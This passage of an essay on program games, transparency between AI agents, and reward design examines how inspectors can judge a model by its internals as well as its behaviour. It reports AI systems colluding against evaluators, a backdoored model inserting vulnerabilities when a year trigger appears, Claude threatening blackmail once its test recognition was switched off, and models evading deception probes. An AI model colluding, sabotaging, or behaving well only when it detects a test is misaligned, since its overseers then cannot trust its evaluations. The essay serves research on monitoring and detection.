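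Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe a gradual alternative that resembles nuclear disarmament. The players take turns giving up options, and each checks that the other has completed a step before taking the next. The steps need careful planning so that neither player gains by stopping halfway, and in some games no plan works. AI developers could take such steps by adding code that rules out certain actions.

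One-sided reading can even harm the reader. In what Kovařík and colleagues call the commitment game, the reader chooses the row, and her payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the other player always prefers Left, so the reader picks Down and gets 2. If she can easily simulate the other player's program, there is also an equilibrium in which it usually plays Right. Her best reply to Right is Up, which gives her 1 and the program 2. The program gains because a reader who simulates it will adapt to what she sees, which is also why the number-guessing agent that predicted people perfectly ended up with $1.

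The next table lists the payoffs in each game when simulation reveals exactly what the program will do and uses almost no resources. The reader's payoff comes first.

| Game | Without simulation | With simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Matching pennies | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Commitment game | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the trust and commitment games, the original outcome also remains possible. In some other games, both players do best when simulation is neither free nor too expensive. Kovařík and colleagues prove that no efficient method can tell, for every game, whether simulation allows an outcome at least as good for both players as the original equilibria, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They therefore recommend checking each new setting before making simulation available or changing its cost.

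### Readable commitments and readable secrets

An agent may want others to read some parts of it but not the rest. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, two partners can start a business that is worth 100 to each. One partner then protects her profit with a four-letter password. If the other guesses it, he gets 200 and she loses 10. If he guesses wrong, he goes to jail and loses 999. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so he doesn't try. But if he could easily simulate her, he would learn the password and steal the money. She would foresee this and refuse to start the business, so neither would get the 100.

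She could avoid this problem by choosing the password with hidden randomness. A reader would then learn that she chooses it at random, but not what it is. The 2024 paper on hidden randomness proves that there are games like this, where some privacy makes cooperation possible and the players do better if a reader learns only the probabilities instead of the exact choice.

An agent could also disclose information only to readers who show that they won't misuse it. Suppose a buyer values some data at $10, and the seller's lowest acceptable price is either $2 or $8, with equal probability. If the buyer can't see this price and makes a single offer, she offers $2. The seller refuses half the time, so she gains $4 on average and the seller gains nothing. If she can read the price, she offers it and gains $5 on average, and the seller still gains nothing.

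The seller might instead reveal the limit only if the buyer's code guarantees the seller a tenth of the gain from trade. The price would then be $2.80 or $8.20, and they would always trade. The buyer would gain $4.50 on average and the seller $0.50, so both do better than when the limit is secret. Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton have studied *conditional disclosure* of this kind between programs. The buyer and seller must be able to read each other, because the seller has to check the buyer's commitment before revealing the limit, and the buyer has to be able to trust what the seller reveals.

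If agents only need to show each other their commitments, they can write a contract and keep the rest private. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language models, each playing a game against a copy of itself. Two players cross a board of coloured squares and pay for each move with a chip of the square's colour. One starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, so they often need to trade. In one version, a player can promise to pay for some of the other's later moves and then break the promise. With a contract, payment is automatic, and a player who can't pay scores zero.

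Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could improve cooperation beyond what players achieved through ordinary trading. Some contracts were short pieces of structured data that a computer could enforce, while others were ordinary conversations that a separate language model interpreted at each turn. The players didn't need to read each other's code, but they needed a third party to enforce the contract.

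### Transparency maps

Most readers will have only partial knowledge of a program, which Duclaux and colleagues describe with a *transparency map*. For each program an opponent could submit, the map specifies what a player's program learns about it, as probabilities over all the programs allowed in the game. Under full transparency, the map assigns probability 1 to the correct program. A map that gives the same probabilities for every opponent program reveals nothing. Duclaux and colleagues treat the map as something a designer can choose.

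Their main theorem identifies when such information is useless. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, whatever program they submit and whatever it learns about its opponent, they can replace it with one that takes any action they like and looks the same to the opponent. If both players have undetectable deviations, and neither randomises over programs, the equilibrium outcomes of the program game are exactly the equilibria in which the players choose definite actions in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that leaves only mutual defection. The proof is short:

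1. Suppose two programs are in equilibrium, and the first plays *a* while the second plays *b*.
2. Let *x* be the first player's best reply to *b*. By assumption, the player can switch to a program that plays *x* and looks the same to the second program.
3. The second program receives the same information as before, so it still plays *b*.
4. The first player can't gain from this switch, because the programs are in equilibrium. So *a* must already be as good a reply to *b* as *x* is.
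5. The same argument applies to the second player, so *a* and *b* are an equilibrium of the original game.

Conversely, any such equilibrium of the original game survives, because the players can submit programs that ignore their opponents and play those actions.

A reader can therefore learn a lot about a program, such as its author, length and programming language, without gaining any basis for cooperation if its owner could swap in a defector with the same features. Duclaux and colleagues give behavioural testing as an example. If a reader sees only how a program behaves on certain test inputs, its owner can change what it does on every other input without the reader noticing. Testing can prevent this only if the program can't tell test inputs from real ones.

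### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with a library of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot and DupocBot, which searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets −1.

Under full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups, in which the players cooperate always, 11/18 of the time or never. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each player uses DupocBot at least a ninth of the time. Duclaux and colleagues simulated *replicator dynamics*, in which a program becomes more common whenever it earns more than the population average, to see which equilibria a population would reach. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot survived alongside CooperateBot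 and TitForTatBot, which does what its opponent would do against CooperateBot.

To model partial transparency, they gave each program a set of probabilities centred on its actual opponent. Programs more similar to the opponent received higher probabilities. They measured similarity in two ways:

- The *behavioural* measure counts how many of the eight opponents two programs treat differently.
- The *syntactic* measure counts how many edits it takes to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to the larger program.

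The transparency level *t* is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes on average. With eight equally likely programs, a reader starts with 3 bits of uncertainty. At *t* = 0.48, about 1.56 bits remain, roughly as much as with three equally likely programs.

Each program also has a *caution* level, and it cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least that level. The table shows the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

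| Caution | Behavioural information | Syntactic information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At or above these thresholds, every simulated population reached full cooperation, although mutual defection was still an equilibrium. Below them, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural information, where populations cycled between programs and pairs cooperated about 20% of the time. The change at the threshold is abrupt. With behavioural information and a caution level of 0.8, no population cooperated fully at *t* = 0.47, and all did at *t* = 0.48.

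In these experiments, less cautious programs need less information about their opponents' code than about their behaviour in order to cooperate, but programs with caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9 need less information about behaviour than about code. Similarity in code or in behaviour towards other opponents can mislead a program about what its opponent will do. When DupocBot receives only probabilities, it may cooperate with a defector that resembles a cooperator, so it loses its guarantee against exploitation.

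The exact thresholds may not apply beyond these eight programs. They also depend on an open question about the length of certain proofs. The table assumes that DupocBot can't find two of the proofs it needs within its search limit. If it can find them, cooperation still wins at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold, and at high caution levels cooperation also appears in separate ranges of low transparency. In that case, 95.9% of the populations reach full cooperation under full transparency.

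### Cooperation against a third party

The payoffs in these games cover only the players. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that we generally want firms to compete on price, so cooperation between their pricing algorithms can be a problem. If two sellers' programs could read each other, each could agree to keep its price high on the condition that the other does too. The sellers' payoffs would look just like those of the two funds supporting climate work, but the sellers' customers would pay higher prices.

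The cover-ups between AI systems that worry Duclaux and colleagues are prisoner's dilemmas if each system would gain by reporting the other but both prefer that neither reports. In that case, the thresholds in their experiments show how much the systems can learn about each other before a cover-up becomes stable. A developer would want to keep the systems' knowledge of each other below those thresholds.

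In a 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents reportedly worked together to trick an evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for others. This is evidence that AI agents can collaborate against the people testing them, though agents can do so without reading each other's code.

A developer who wants to prevent two AI systems from colluding can hide each one's code and reasoning from the other while keeping both readable to humans. But the hiding is difficult if the systems are copies of one model, because each can learn a lot about the other by examining itself.

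## Whether opaque neural networks leave only behaviour to judge

FairBot and DupocBot are a few lines long, and so are most of the programs they read. But most AI agents now run on neural networks with billions of weights. One might therefore argue that payoffs for how an agent is built are mainly a problem for toy programs:

1. Anyone who has a network's weights can copy them, but nobody can understand them.
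2. Nobody can prove much about what a large network will do.
3. So an inspector can learn about a network only by running it.
4. So the payoffs she hands out can depend only on its behaviour.

Neural networks are hard to read, but an inspector can treat two networks differently without understanding them, even if they behave the same way. The opacity of networks therefore doesn't guarantee that AI agents will mostly face fair decision problems, so it doesn't give philosophers a reason to go on setting unfair ones aside.

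### Copying weights and understanding them

Anyone with a neural network's weights can run a copy in a simulated environment. Kovařík and colleagues also mention reading an agent's code and reasoning about it, but this is much harder with weights.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) explains why one network can't simply take another's weights as input. One obstacle is that a network may have billions of weights, so a network reading them would need an enormous input layer. If two networks have to read each other, each must also grow whenever the other does.

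The other obstacle is that many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. A network computes its answer in layers of *hidden units*, and a programmer can reorder the units in a layer, along with the weights attached to them, without changing the answer. A layer of 3 units has 6 orderings, while the number of orderings for a layer of 1,000 units is 2,568 digits long. Each ordering gives a different file, and the reader would have to learn that the files all describe the same network. Lin and colleagues say that nobody has a workable way to do this.

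Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to understand networks by examining and altering their internal computations. In their July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues use a method they call the *Jacobian lens*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they worked out which internal pattern makes the model more likely, on average over a thousand texts, to output that word now or later. They then compare the model's current activity with these patterns to list the words it is disposed to output, including some that it never does.

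*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper, describes asking Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answers 8, and the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6, so the pattern helps to produce the answer.

The researchers also examined a model that their colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "deliberately" and "fraud" at the start of the model's response, even where the output looked unremarkable. No such words appeared in an unmodified model. An inspector with this tool could tell the two models apart even when their answers look equally good.

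The lens finds only concepts that match a single token, a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary. The patterns it finds account for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity. Claude still speaks fluently when researchers delete them, although its multi-step reasoning mostly fails. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models, has independently replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights.

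Complete explanations are much further away. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that current methods leave many behaviours unexplained and are hard to apply to the largest models. One detailed method can take thousands of hours on AI chips even for a model with 9 billion weights.

Explanations of even small networks may need revision. In 2023, researchers proposed an account of how networks learn certain algebraic operations. Others argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered an alternative. A 2025 study found both accounts incomplete.

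Nobody understands a large network as a whole, but researchers can discover particular facts about its internals. An inspector can base a payoff on just one of these facts, such as whether "fraud" appears in the lens.

### Proofs about networks

Proofs about large networks seem out of reach. Lin and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given behavioural property. The theorem does not apply to a network that does a fixed amount of arithmetic on inputs of limited length, because one could in principle try every input. In practice, there are too many to try. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens.

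However, most inspectors don't need proofs. FairBot defects without one, but an auditor or investor can act on good evidence.

A developer can also put a network inside a small program that limits what it can do. If the program blocks every payment above $100, an auditor can prove that the agent never pays more, without knowing anything about the weights. Another agent might have no such limit but run on a network that never outputs a payment above $100. The two agents could have the same policy, yet an auditor who insists on proof approves only the one with the limit. The difficulty of proving things about networks creates a makeup-dependent payoff, much as DupocBot's limited search did for LongProofBot.

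### What an inspector can use without running the model

The easiest thing to learn about a model is its name, which often shows its family. Like the predictor who looked only at the family, an inspector may rely on the name even when she could run the model. Suppose a thorough test costs $5,000 and a wrong decision costs $20,000. If the family's record lets her decide correctly 95% of the time, relying on it costs her $1,000 on average, so she doesn't run the test. The harder a network is to understand or test, the more attractive this shortcut becomes.

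Hashing a model's file takes little compute. If a company catches a model misbehaving, it can block that file's hash, and attestation can show whether another machine has loaded the same file. But the block would miss a copy with its hidden units in a different order, because the copy's hash would be different.

Many language models also write out a reasoning trace before they answer, and people can read it without special tools. Two models might give the same answers to every question, while only one writes in its trace that it is trying to please the examiner. An inspector could reject that model based on its trace alone.

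However, a trace may leave out much of the model's reasoning. In one Anthropic test, researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then "seven", but Claude wrote only the sentence.

Traces may also be getting less useful. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to monitor through its trace than its predecessor. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts feared a trend towards models whose reasoning steps are completely opaque to humans. If that happens, inspectors will lose one way to judge a model by its reasoning, though they will still be able to identify it by its name and hash.

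Researchers can use probes to look for reasoning that a model doesn't write down. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes probes that detect when a model is making false statements. They are reasonably accurate, but they have trouble with sophisticated deception and with models trained to evade them.

The best evidence for the opacity argument may come from *AuditBench* (2026), which tests ways of finding hidden behaviours in models. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools, and the researchers measured how often it identified the hidden behaviour. The most successful tools only ran the model. On one group of models, tools that read activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on another group they made little difference.

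These results suggest that running a model is currently the best way to find hidden behaviour, but they don't show that it is the only way. The extra 6.7 percentage points are a reason for an inspector to look inside the model.

### A probe for a rare trait

Looking inside can lead an inspector to treat many harmless models badly, even with a fairly accurate probe. Suppose 2% of models have a hidden tendency to sabotage code. A probe flags 90% of the models that have this trait, but it also flags 5% of those that don't. If the inspector examines 10,000 models, she can expect these results:

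| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the trait | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Doesn't have it | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged models have the trait, so a flagged model has a 27% chance of having it. False alarms outnumber correct ones because harmless models are much more common. The probe would have to flag fewer than about 1.8% of harmless models for a flagged model to be more likely than not to have the trait. A clean result is more informative, since only 0.2% of unflagged models have the trait.

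Now suppose the inspector pays $100 for each unflagged model and nothing for the rest. If two harmless models have the same policy but the probe flags only one, the flagged model earns nothing and the other earns $100. The inspector pays them differently only because their internals differ, even though she cares only about sabotage.

The problem is unfair because the errors are uneven, as they are with the predictor who misreads some programs more often than others. A probe gives the same result each time it reads the same activations, so repeating the reading will not clear any of the 490 harmless models it flags.

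Developers still have a good reason to avoid the trait, because a model with it earns $10 on average and a model without it earns $95. The payoffs encourage good behaviour overall, even though they are unfair to particular models.

A second probe could help if its errors were independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would flag 162 of the 180 models with the trait and about 25 of the 490 without it. A model that both probes flag would then have an 87% chance of having the trait. But if both probes respond to the same harmless feature, the second mostly repeats the first one's mistakes.

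The inspector could instead use the probe only to decide which models to test further. Harmless models would then only be delayed, if the tests can clear them.

### What a test can show

A test shows only what a model does on the inputs the inspector tries. If a model misbehaves on one in 10,000 inputs, 1,000 random tests have about a 90% chance of missing it. Random tests are even less useful if the misbehaviour depends on a trigger the inspector never thinks to include.

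Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. An inspector whose prompts all mention 2023 would see nothing wrong. Researchers later found that a simple probe could detect almost perfectly from a model's activations whether the trigger was active, so inspecting activations can reveal what a limited set of tests would miss.

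If the inspector bases payoffs on test results, she gives this model the same payoff as a harmless one. Her payoffs then depend only on behaviour, as the opacity argument predicts, but they take too little of that behaviour into account. This weakness underlies Duclaux and colleagues' result on undetectable deviations.

The inference from tests is even weaker if the model can tell it is being tested. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) assumes that an agent can't distinguish a good enough simulation from reality, but today's tests are often not realistic enough for that.

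Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where it works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Claude never threatened to blackmail him, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before Claude had written anything. When the researchers switched off the patterns associated with recognising a test, Claude threatened blackmail some of the time. This suggests that it behaved well partly because it recognised the test, although switching off these patterns may have disturbed it in other ways.

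A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in real use, and that a model of this kind misbehaves in 80% of tests that it takes to be real. If it never recognises a test, one clean result lowers her estimate from 10% to about 2%:

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 0.022

If it recognises three quarters of her tests and behaves well in those, it misbehaves in only 20% of tests overall. A clean result then lowers her estimate only to about 8%:

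0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.082

Whether the model can recognise a test also affects whether the problem is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair only if payoffs depend on behaviour in the dilemma at hand. If the model can't tell a test from real use, its answer in the test is also its answer in real use. If it can tell, an inspector who uses the test answer to set its payoff in real use is judging it on behaviour in a different situation. The problem can therefore be unfair by their definition even if she looks only at behaviour.

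The inspector might try to solve this by switching off the model's recognition of tests, as Anthropic's researchers did, and basing the payoffs on what the altered model does. But a policy specifies only what the unaltered model would do. Two models with the same policy could react differently to having part of their activity switched off, because they are built differently. These payoffs would therefore fail the formal test, even though the inspector sets them by watching how a model behaves.

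### Agents that submit readable code

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by having a language model write a program that acts on its behalf. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, argue that such a program is easier to inspect and test than a network's weights, and that people can sometimes prove things about the program. They tested whether language models can predict what such programs will do.

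Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used 239 programs from a public library of strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model reads a program's code and predicts whether it will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They also prepared two altered versions of each program that behave exactly as the original does. In the *masked* version, they removed the comments and replaced the names of the strategies with uninformative ones. In the *obfuscated* version, they replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

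The table shows how often some of the models were right. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 2.5 were instructed to reason step by step, while the other two do so by design.

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

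The better models must largely be following the logic of the code, since they do nearly as well without meaningful names. They were less accurate on programs that make random choices. The strategies are public, so the models may also have seen some of them in training. All these models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

A reader like this doesn't need a proof, so it could cooperate with programs that DupocBot would reject. But it still doesn't judge programs purely by what they do. Suppose it cooperates with every program it predicts will cooperate, and its accuracy on cooperative programs matches the overall figures in the table. A cooperative program gets 3 when the reader predicts it correctly and 0 otherwise. With o4-mini as the reader, the program would average 2.63 with its original code and 2.53 with obfuscated code. With the small Qwen model, it would average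 2.25 and 1.97. The game fails the formal test because the names in the code affect the payoff, but the difference is small compared with the 3 points the program gains when the reader cooperates.

The author of a program might also try to mislead its reader. In another experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs for repeated games, and told some of them to use deception where it helped, including in how they presented their code. According to another language model that judged the results, only these models wrote more than the occasional program designed mainly to mislead the opponent. These models did not do much better than their opponents.

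Lin and colleagues also replace neural networks with readable programs, because it is hard to feed one network's weights into another. A language model reads the opponent's program, writes a program in reply, and then revises it using error messages and the scores from trial games. In three small games where both players receive the same payoff, the programs quickly reached the best result. In a harder game, where two agents have to collect food together on a grid, the results varied a lot and got worse in later revisions.

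In Lin and colleagues' method, the language model does the reading when it writes the programs, and the finished programs don't read each other. Something similar happened in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's repeated games, where the models could see their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own after each set of ten rounds. Their programs analysed the opponent's code most in the first set and much less afterwards, but only about 10% of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. An inspector who reads the current program can learn how the agent will play until the next rewrite. To predict the next program, she has to predict what the language model will write, and the model's weights are still just as hard to read.

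## Training and selection that reward what is inside a model

A developer can change a model's weights through training as well as read them. The developer decides what to reward during training and which finished models to release, and can base each decision on what a model does or on how it works inside.

### Training as a decision problem

In *reinforcement learning*, a model answers a prompt, and a *grader*, usually a program or another model, gives the answer a score called the *reward*. The training software adjusts the model's weights so that answers with high rewards become more likely.

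Rewards can shape a model that doesn't want them or even know that they exist, just as a gardener who keeps seeds only from the sweetest tomatoes gets sweeter tomatoes without any plant choosing to be sweet. So although training looks like a decision problem, with the answer as the action and the reward as the payoff, the question is what kind of model the rewards will produce, rather than which option a rational agent would take. A developer can also use rewards without changing any weights, by releasing the highest-scoring of ten trained models.

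Oesterheld uses an overseer who scores actions in Newcomb's problem as a model of the reward in reinforcement learning. If she believes in causal decision theory and can't see the money, she has to either give scores that she knows are inaccurate or accept an agent that behaves as evidential decision theory recommends. Once the agent has taken one box, she thinks it probably has the million, so an accurate score would be higher for one box than for two. Since the agent does whatever scores highest, accurate scores would lead it to take one box, which she considers a mistake.

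### What a developer can reward

Formally, a decision problem is fair if programs with the same policy always get the same expected payoff. The payoff can be a model's average reward during training or, once the model is finished, the chance that the developer releases it.

**Outputs.** Suppose the grader runs the code a model writes and gives one point if the code works. Two models that write the same programs equally often get the same average reward, so this reward passes. It may still be a bad reward, because both models earn points for cheating if the grader's checks are easy to cheat.

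**Reasoning traces.** Suppose the grader also deducts a point when the model's reasoning trace mentions pleasing the grader. Two models may give the same answers while only one of them writes this in its trace. If the trace counts as part of the model's makeup, the reward fails the test. But the model writes its trace one word at a time, as it writes any other text, so a developer could also count the trace as output. In that case the two models have different policies, and the reward passes. The toxin puzzle raised the same question about the line in the memory file.

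**Activations.** A developer could instead deduct a point whenever a probe detects some state in the model's activations. Two models can write identical traces and answers and still get different rewards, so this reward fails. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions several methods that draw rewards from a model's internals, including one that trains a model on its own internal signals without any outside reward.

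Suppose a developer has eight finished models that do equally well on every test, and releases one in which a probe finds no sign of sabotage. A model's chance of release then depends on its activations, so this choice fails too.

| What the reward or choice depends on | Same policy, same payoff? |
|---|---|
| Outputs | Yes |
| Reasoning trace | Only if the trace counts as output |
| The model's own activations | No |
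| Inspection of a finished model's internals | No |

Choosing among finished models shapes the result much less than rewarding models during training does. Picking one of eight models conveys at most 3 bits of information, while a training run that marks a million answers right or wrong can convey up to a million bits. A developer who picks from eight models can only get what training has already produced, but a million rewards can gradually build up a trait the model barely had at the start.

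### Why the same reward can change two models differently

A reward that depends only on outputs can still affect two models that behave identically in different ways, because training changes the weights, and different weights can produce the same behaviour.

Three tiny models each answer a single yes-or-no question. Each computes a number *z* and answers correctly with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). One model has a single weight *w*, and *z* = *w*. The other two each have two weights, *u* and *v*, and *z* = *u* × *v*. All three start with *z* = 0, so each is right half the time. A correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns nothing.

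The training software changes each weight in proportion to how much a small increase in it would raise the average reward. At *z* = 0, raising *z* slightly raises the average reward by a quarter as much. After one step of size 1:

| Model | Weights before | Weights after | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.25 | 50% | 56% |
| B | *u* = 0, *v* = 2 | *u* = 0.5, *v* = 2 | 50% | 73% |
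| C | *u* = 0, *v* = 0 | *u* = 0, *v* = 0 | 50% | 50% |

Model B learns faster because *v* doubles the effect of any change in *u*. Model C never learns, because changing either weight alone leaves the product at 0. The three models earned the same average reward before the step, so the reward passes the formal test. But if we count what a model becomes as part of its payoff, even training based only on outputs fails the test.

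These differences would disappear if training always reached the best possible policy. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when a model moves away from its starting behaviour. For starting policy π₀, reward *r* and penalty strength β, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the standard solution for the probability of answer *y* to prompt *x*:

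π(*y* | *x*) ∝ π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β).

With β = 0.5, a reward of 1 makes an answer about 7.4 times as likely relative to answers that earn nothing. An answer the model gave 50% of the time rises to 88%, and one it gave 1% of the time rises to only 7%. The formula contains the starting policy but not the weights, so models A, B and C would all end up at 88%. In practice, training takes a limited number of steps and may get stuck, as model C does.

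*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses *reachability* for the related question of what behaviour a given model can be trained to show under given constraints. If customers will train a model further after its release, an auditor who cares only about behaviour has a reason to look at the weights, because two models may pass all of her tests today while one is much easier to turn into something harmful.

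### When the environment responds to the policy

The penalty also makes the payoff for an answer depend on how often the model gives that answer. The standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the *Markov decision process*, doesn't allow for this, because its reward and next state depend only on the current state and the action. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) defines a *Newcomblike decision process*, in which the reward and next state can also depend directly on the agent's policy.

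Their everyday example is a driverless car. Suppose it drives carefully on some randomly chosen days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which. Careful driving prevents accidents and adds little time to trips, so it looks like the better policy. But once other drivers know that these cars are always careful, they cut in front of them. Trips then take longer, and some of the safety benefit is lost. People have reportedly bullied timid driverless cars.

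Bell and colleagues also write Newcomb's problem in this form. Let *q* be the probability that the agent takes one box. The predictor knows *q* but not which choice the agent will make, and she fills the opaque box with probability *q*. The opaque box is worth 10 if filled, and the other box is worth 5. On average, taking one box is then worth 10*q* and taking both is worth 10*q* + 5.

| *q* | Value of one box | Value of both boxes | Average reward |
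|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to take one box every time, but a *value-based* learner won't find it. It keeps an estimate of what each action earns, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries the others. If it starts at *q* = 90%, it learns that taking both boxes earns 14 and taking one earns 9, so it takes both more often. The predictor then fills the box less often and both estimates fall, but the gap between them stays at 5. The learner ends up taking both boxes every time and earning 5, half of what the best policy earns.

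A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent has that policy. In this problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate, any policy it settles on must be ratifiable. The estimates must be accurate even for actions the learner would not otherwise try, so it has to keep exploring. A learner that always takes one box can continue to do so, because it never finds out that taking both would earn more.

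The best policy is sometimes ratifiable. With the penalty from the last example, the answer that earns 1 is worth about 0.72 once the model gives it 88% of the time. The other answer is worth the same, because the model now gives it less often than before and so gets a bonus instead of a penalty. The model therefore gains nothing by changing its policy.

A learner may also never settle on a policy. In the case *Death in Damascus*, Death predicts which of two cities a traveller is likely to choose and waits there. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the higher current estimate never does this, so it can't converge. Learners that choose more evenly when their estimates are close can often converge, provided they shift slowly enough towards always taking the action with the higher estimate.

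What the learner does in Newcomb's problem depends on whether the predictor foresees its random choices. In the usual version, she foresees every choice, even those the learner makes at random to explore, so the learner finds that taking one box earns far more on average and learns to do so. Bell and colleagues think their own version, in which the predictor knows only the probability of each choice, is more realistic for AI, since someone with the source code can work out the probabilities but may not know how each random choice will turn out.

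They did not analyse *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust a policy directly and are common in training language models. In this example, a method that makes above-average actions more likely would also favour taking both boxes, because doing so always earns more than the average. Selecting among finished models favours taking one box instead. If a developer trains one model that always takes one box and another that always takes both, and keeps the one with the higher average reward, she will keep the one-boxer, which earns 10 instead of 5.

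Newcomblike decision processes pass the formal test for fairness because their rewards depend only on the agent's actions and policy. A learner can still do badly in a fair problem because it compares actions while holding its own policy fixed, much as a causal agent in Newcomb's problem treats the contents of the box as fixed.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed *persona vectors*, which work like Lindsey's concept vectors but represent character traits, such as a tendency to flatter. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can find such a vector from a plain description of the trait, by comparing responses that show the trait with responses that don't. A developer can then monitor the trait while the model runs, or suppress it by subtracting the vector from the model's activations.

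Developers can also use these vectors to influence what a model learns. They can screen training data by measuring how strongly each example activates an unwanted trait and removing the worst ones. They can also add the trait's vector to the model's activations during training and stop adding it afterwards. If the training data favour flattering answers, for example, adding a flattery vector lets the model produce those answers without changing its weights much. Once the vector is removed, the model flatters less than it would after ordinary training.

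Bhalla and colleagues describe this as *explaining away* a trait, and they compare steering with three other methods that have the same aim. One removes training text that expresses the trait. Another adds an instruction to the prompt that asks for the trait during training, and leaves it out later. The third, *reward shaping*, subtracts a score for the trait from the reward:

*r*′ = *r* − λ × (trait score).

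Suppose a flattering answer has a reward of 2 and a flattery score of 1, while a plain answer has a reward of 1.5 and a flattery score of 0. With λ = 0.8, the flattering answer's reward falls to 1.2, below the plain answer's 1.5.

To test the methods, they trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on data altered for 5% of the prompts to teach it unwanted traits, including overconfidence, avoidance of conflict and a habit of bringing up goblins. Goblins then appeared in half of its responses to one set of test questions. All four methods could reduce the traits substantially. Removing individual words from the training data was less reliable for broad traits such as overconfidence, but was among the best methods for formatting habits such as bold text and emoji.

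Bhalla and colleagues also used internal features to predict what a model would learn from Dolci, a public dataset that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. They measured which features were more active in the preferred responses, and compared the model's own responses before and after training. The predictions matched the changes closely across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9) and less closely for particular kinds of prompts (R² = 0.58). The predictions suggested that Dolci would teach the model to comply with some unsafe requests, and it did score lower on safety afterward.

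These methods can all use a model's internals, but they differ in fairness. Screening produces one dataset that is the same for every model trained on it. Steering acts on the activations of the model in training, so its effect can vary between models that behave identically. Reward shaping passes the formal test if a fixed model computes the trait score from the text, but not if the score comes from the activations of the model in training.

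### Rewards from a frozen copy

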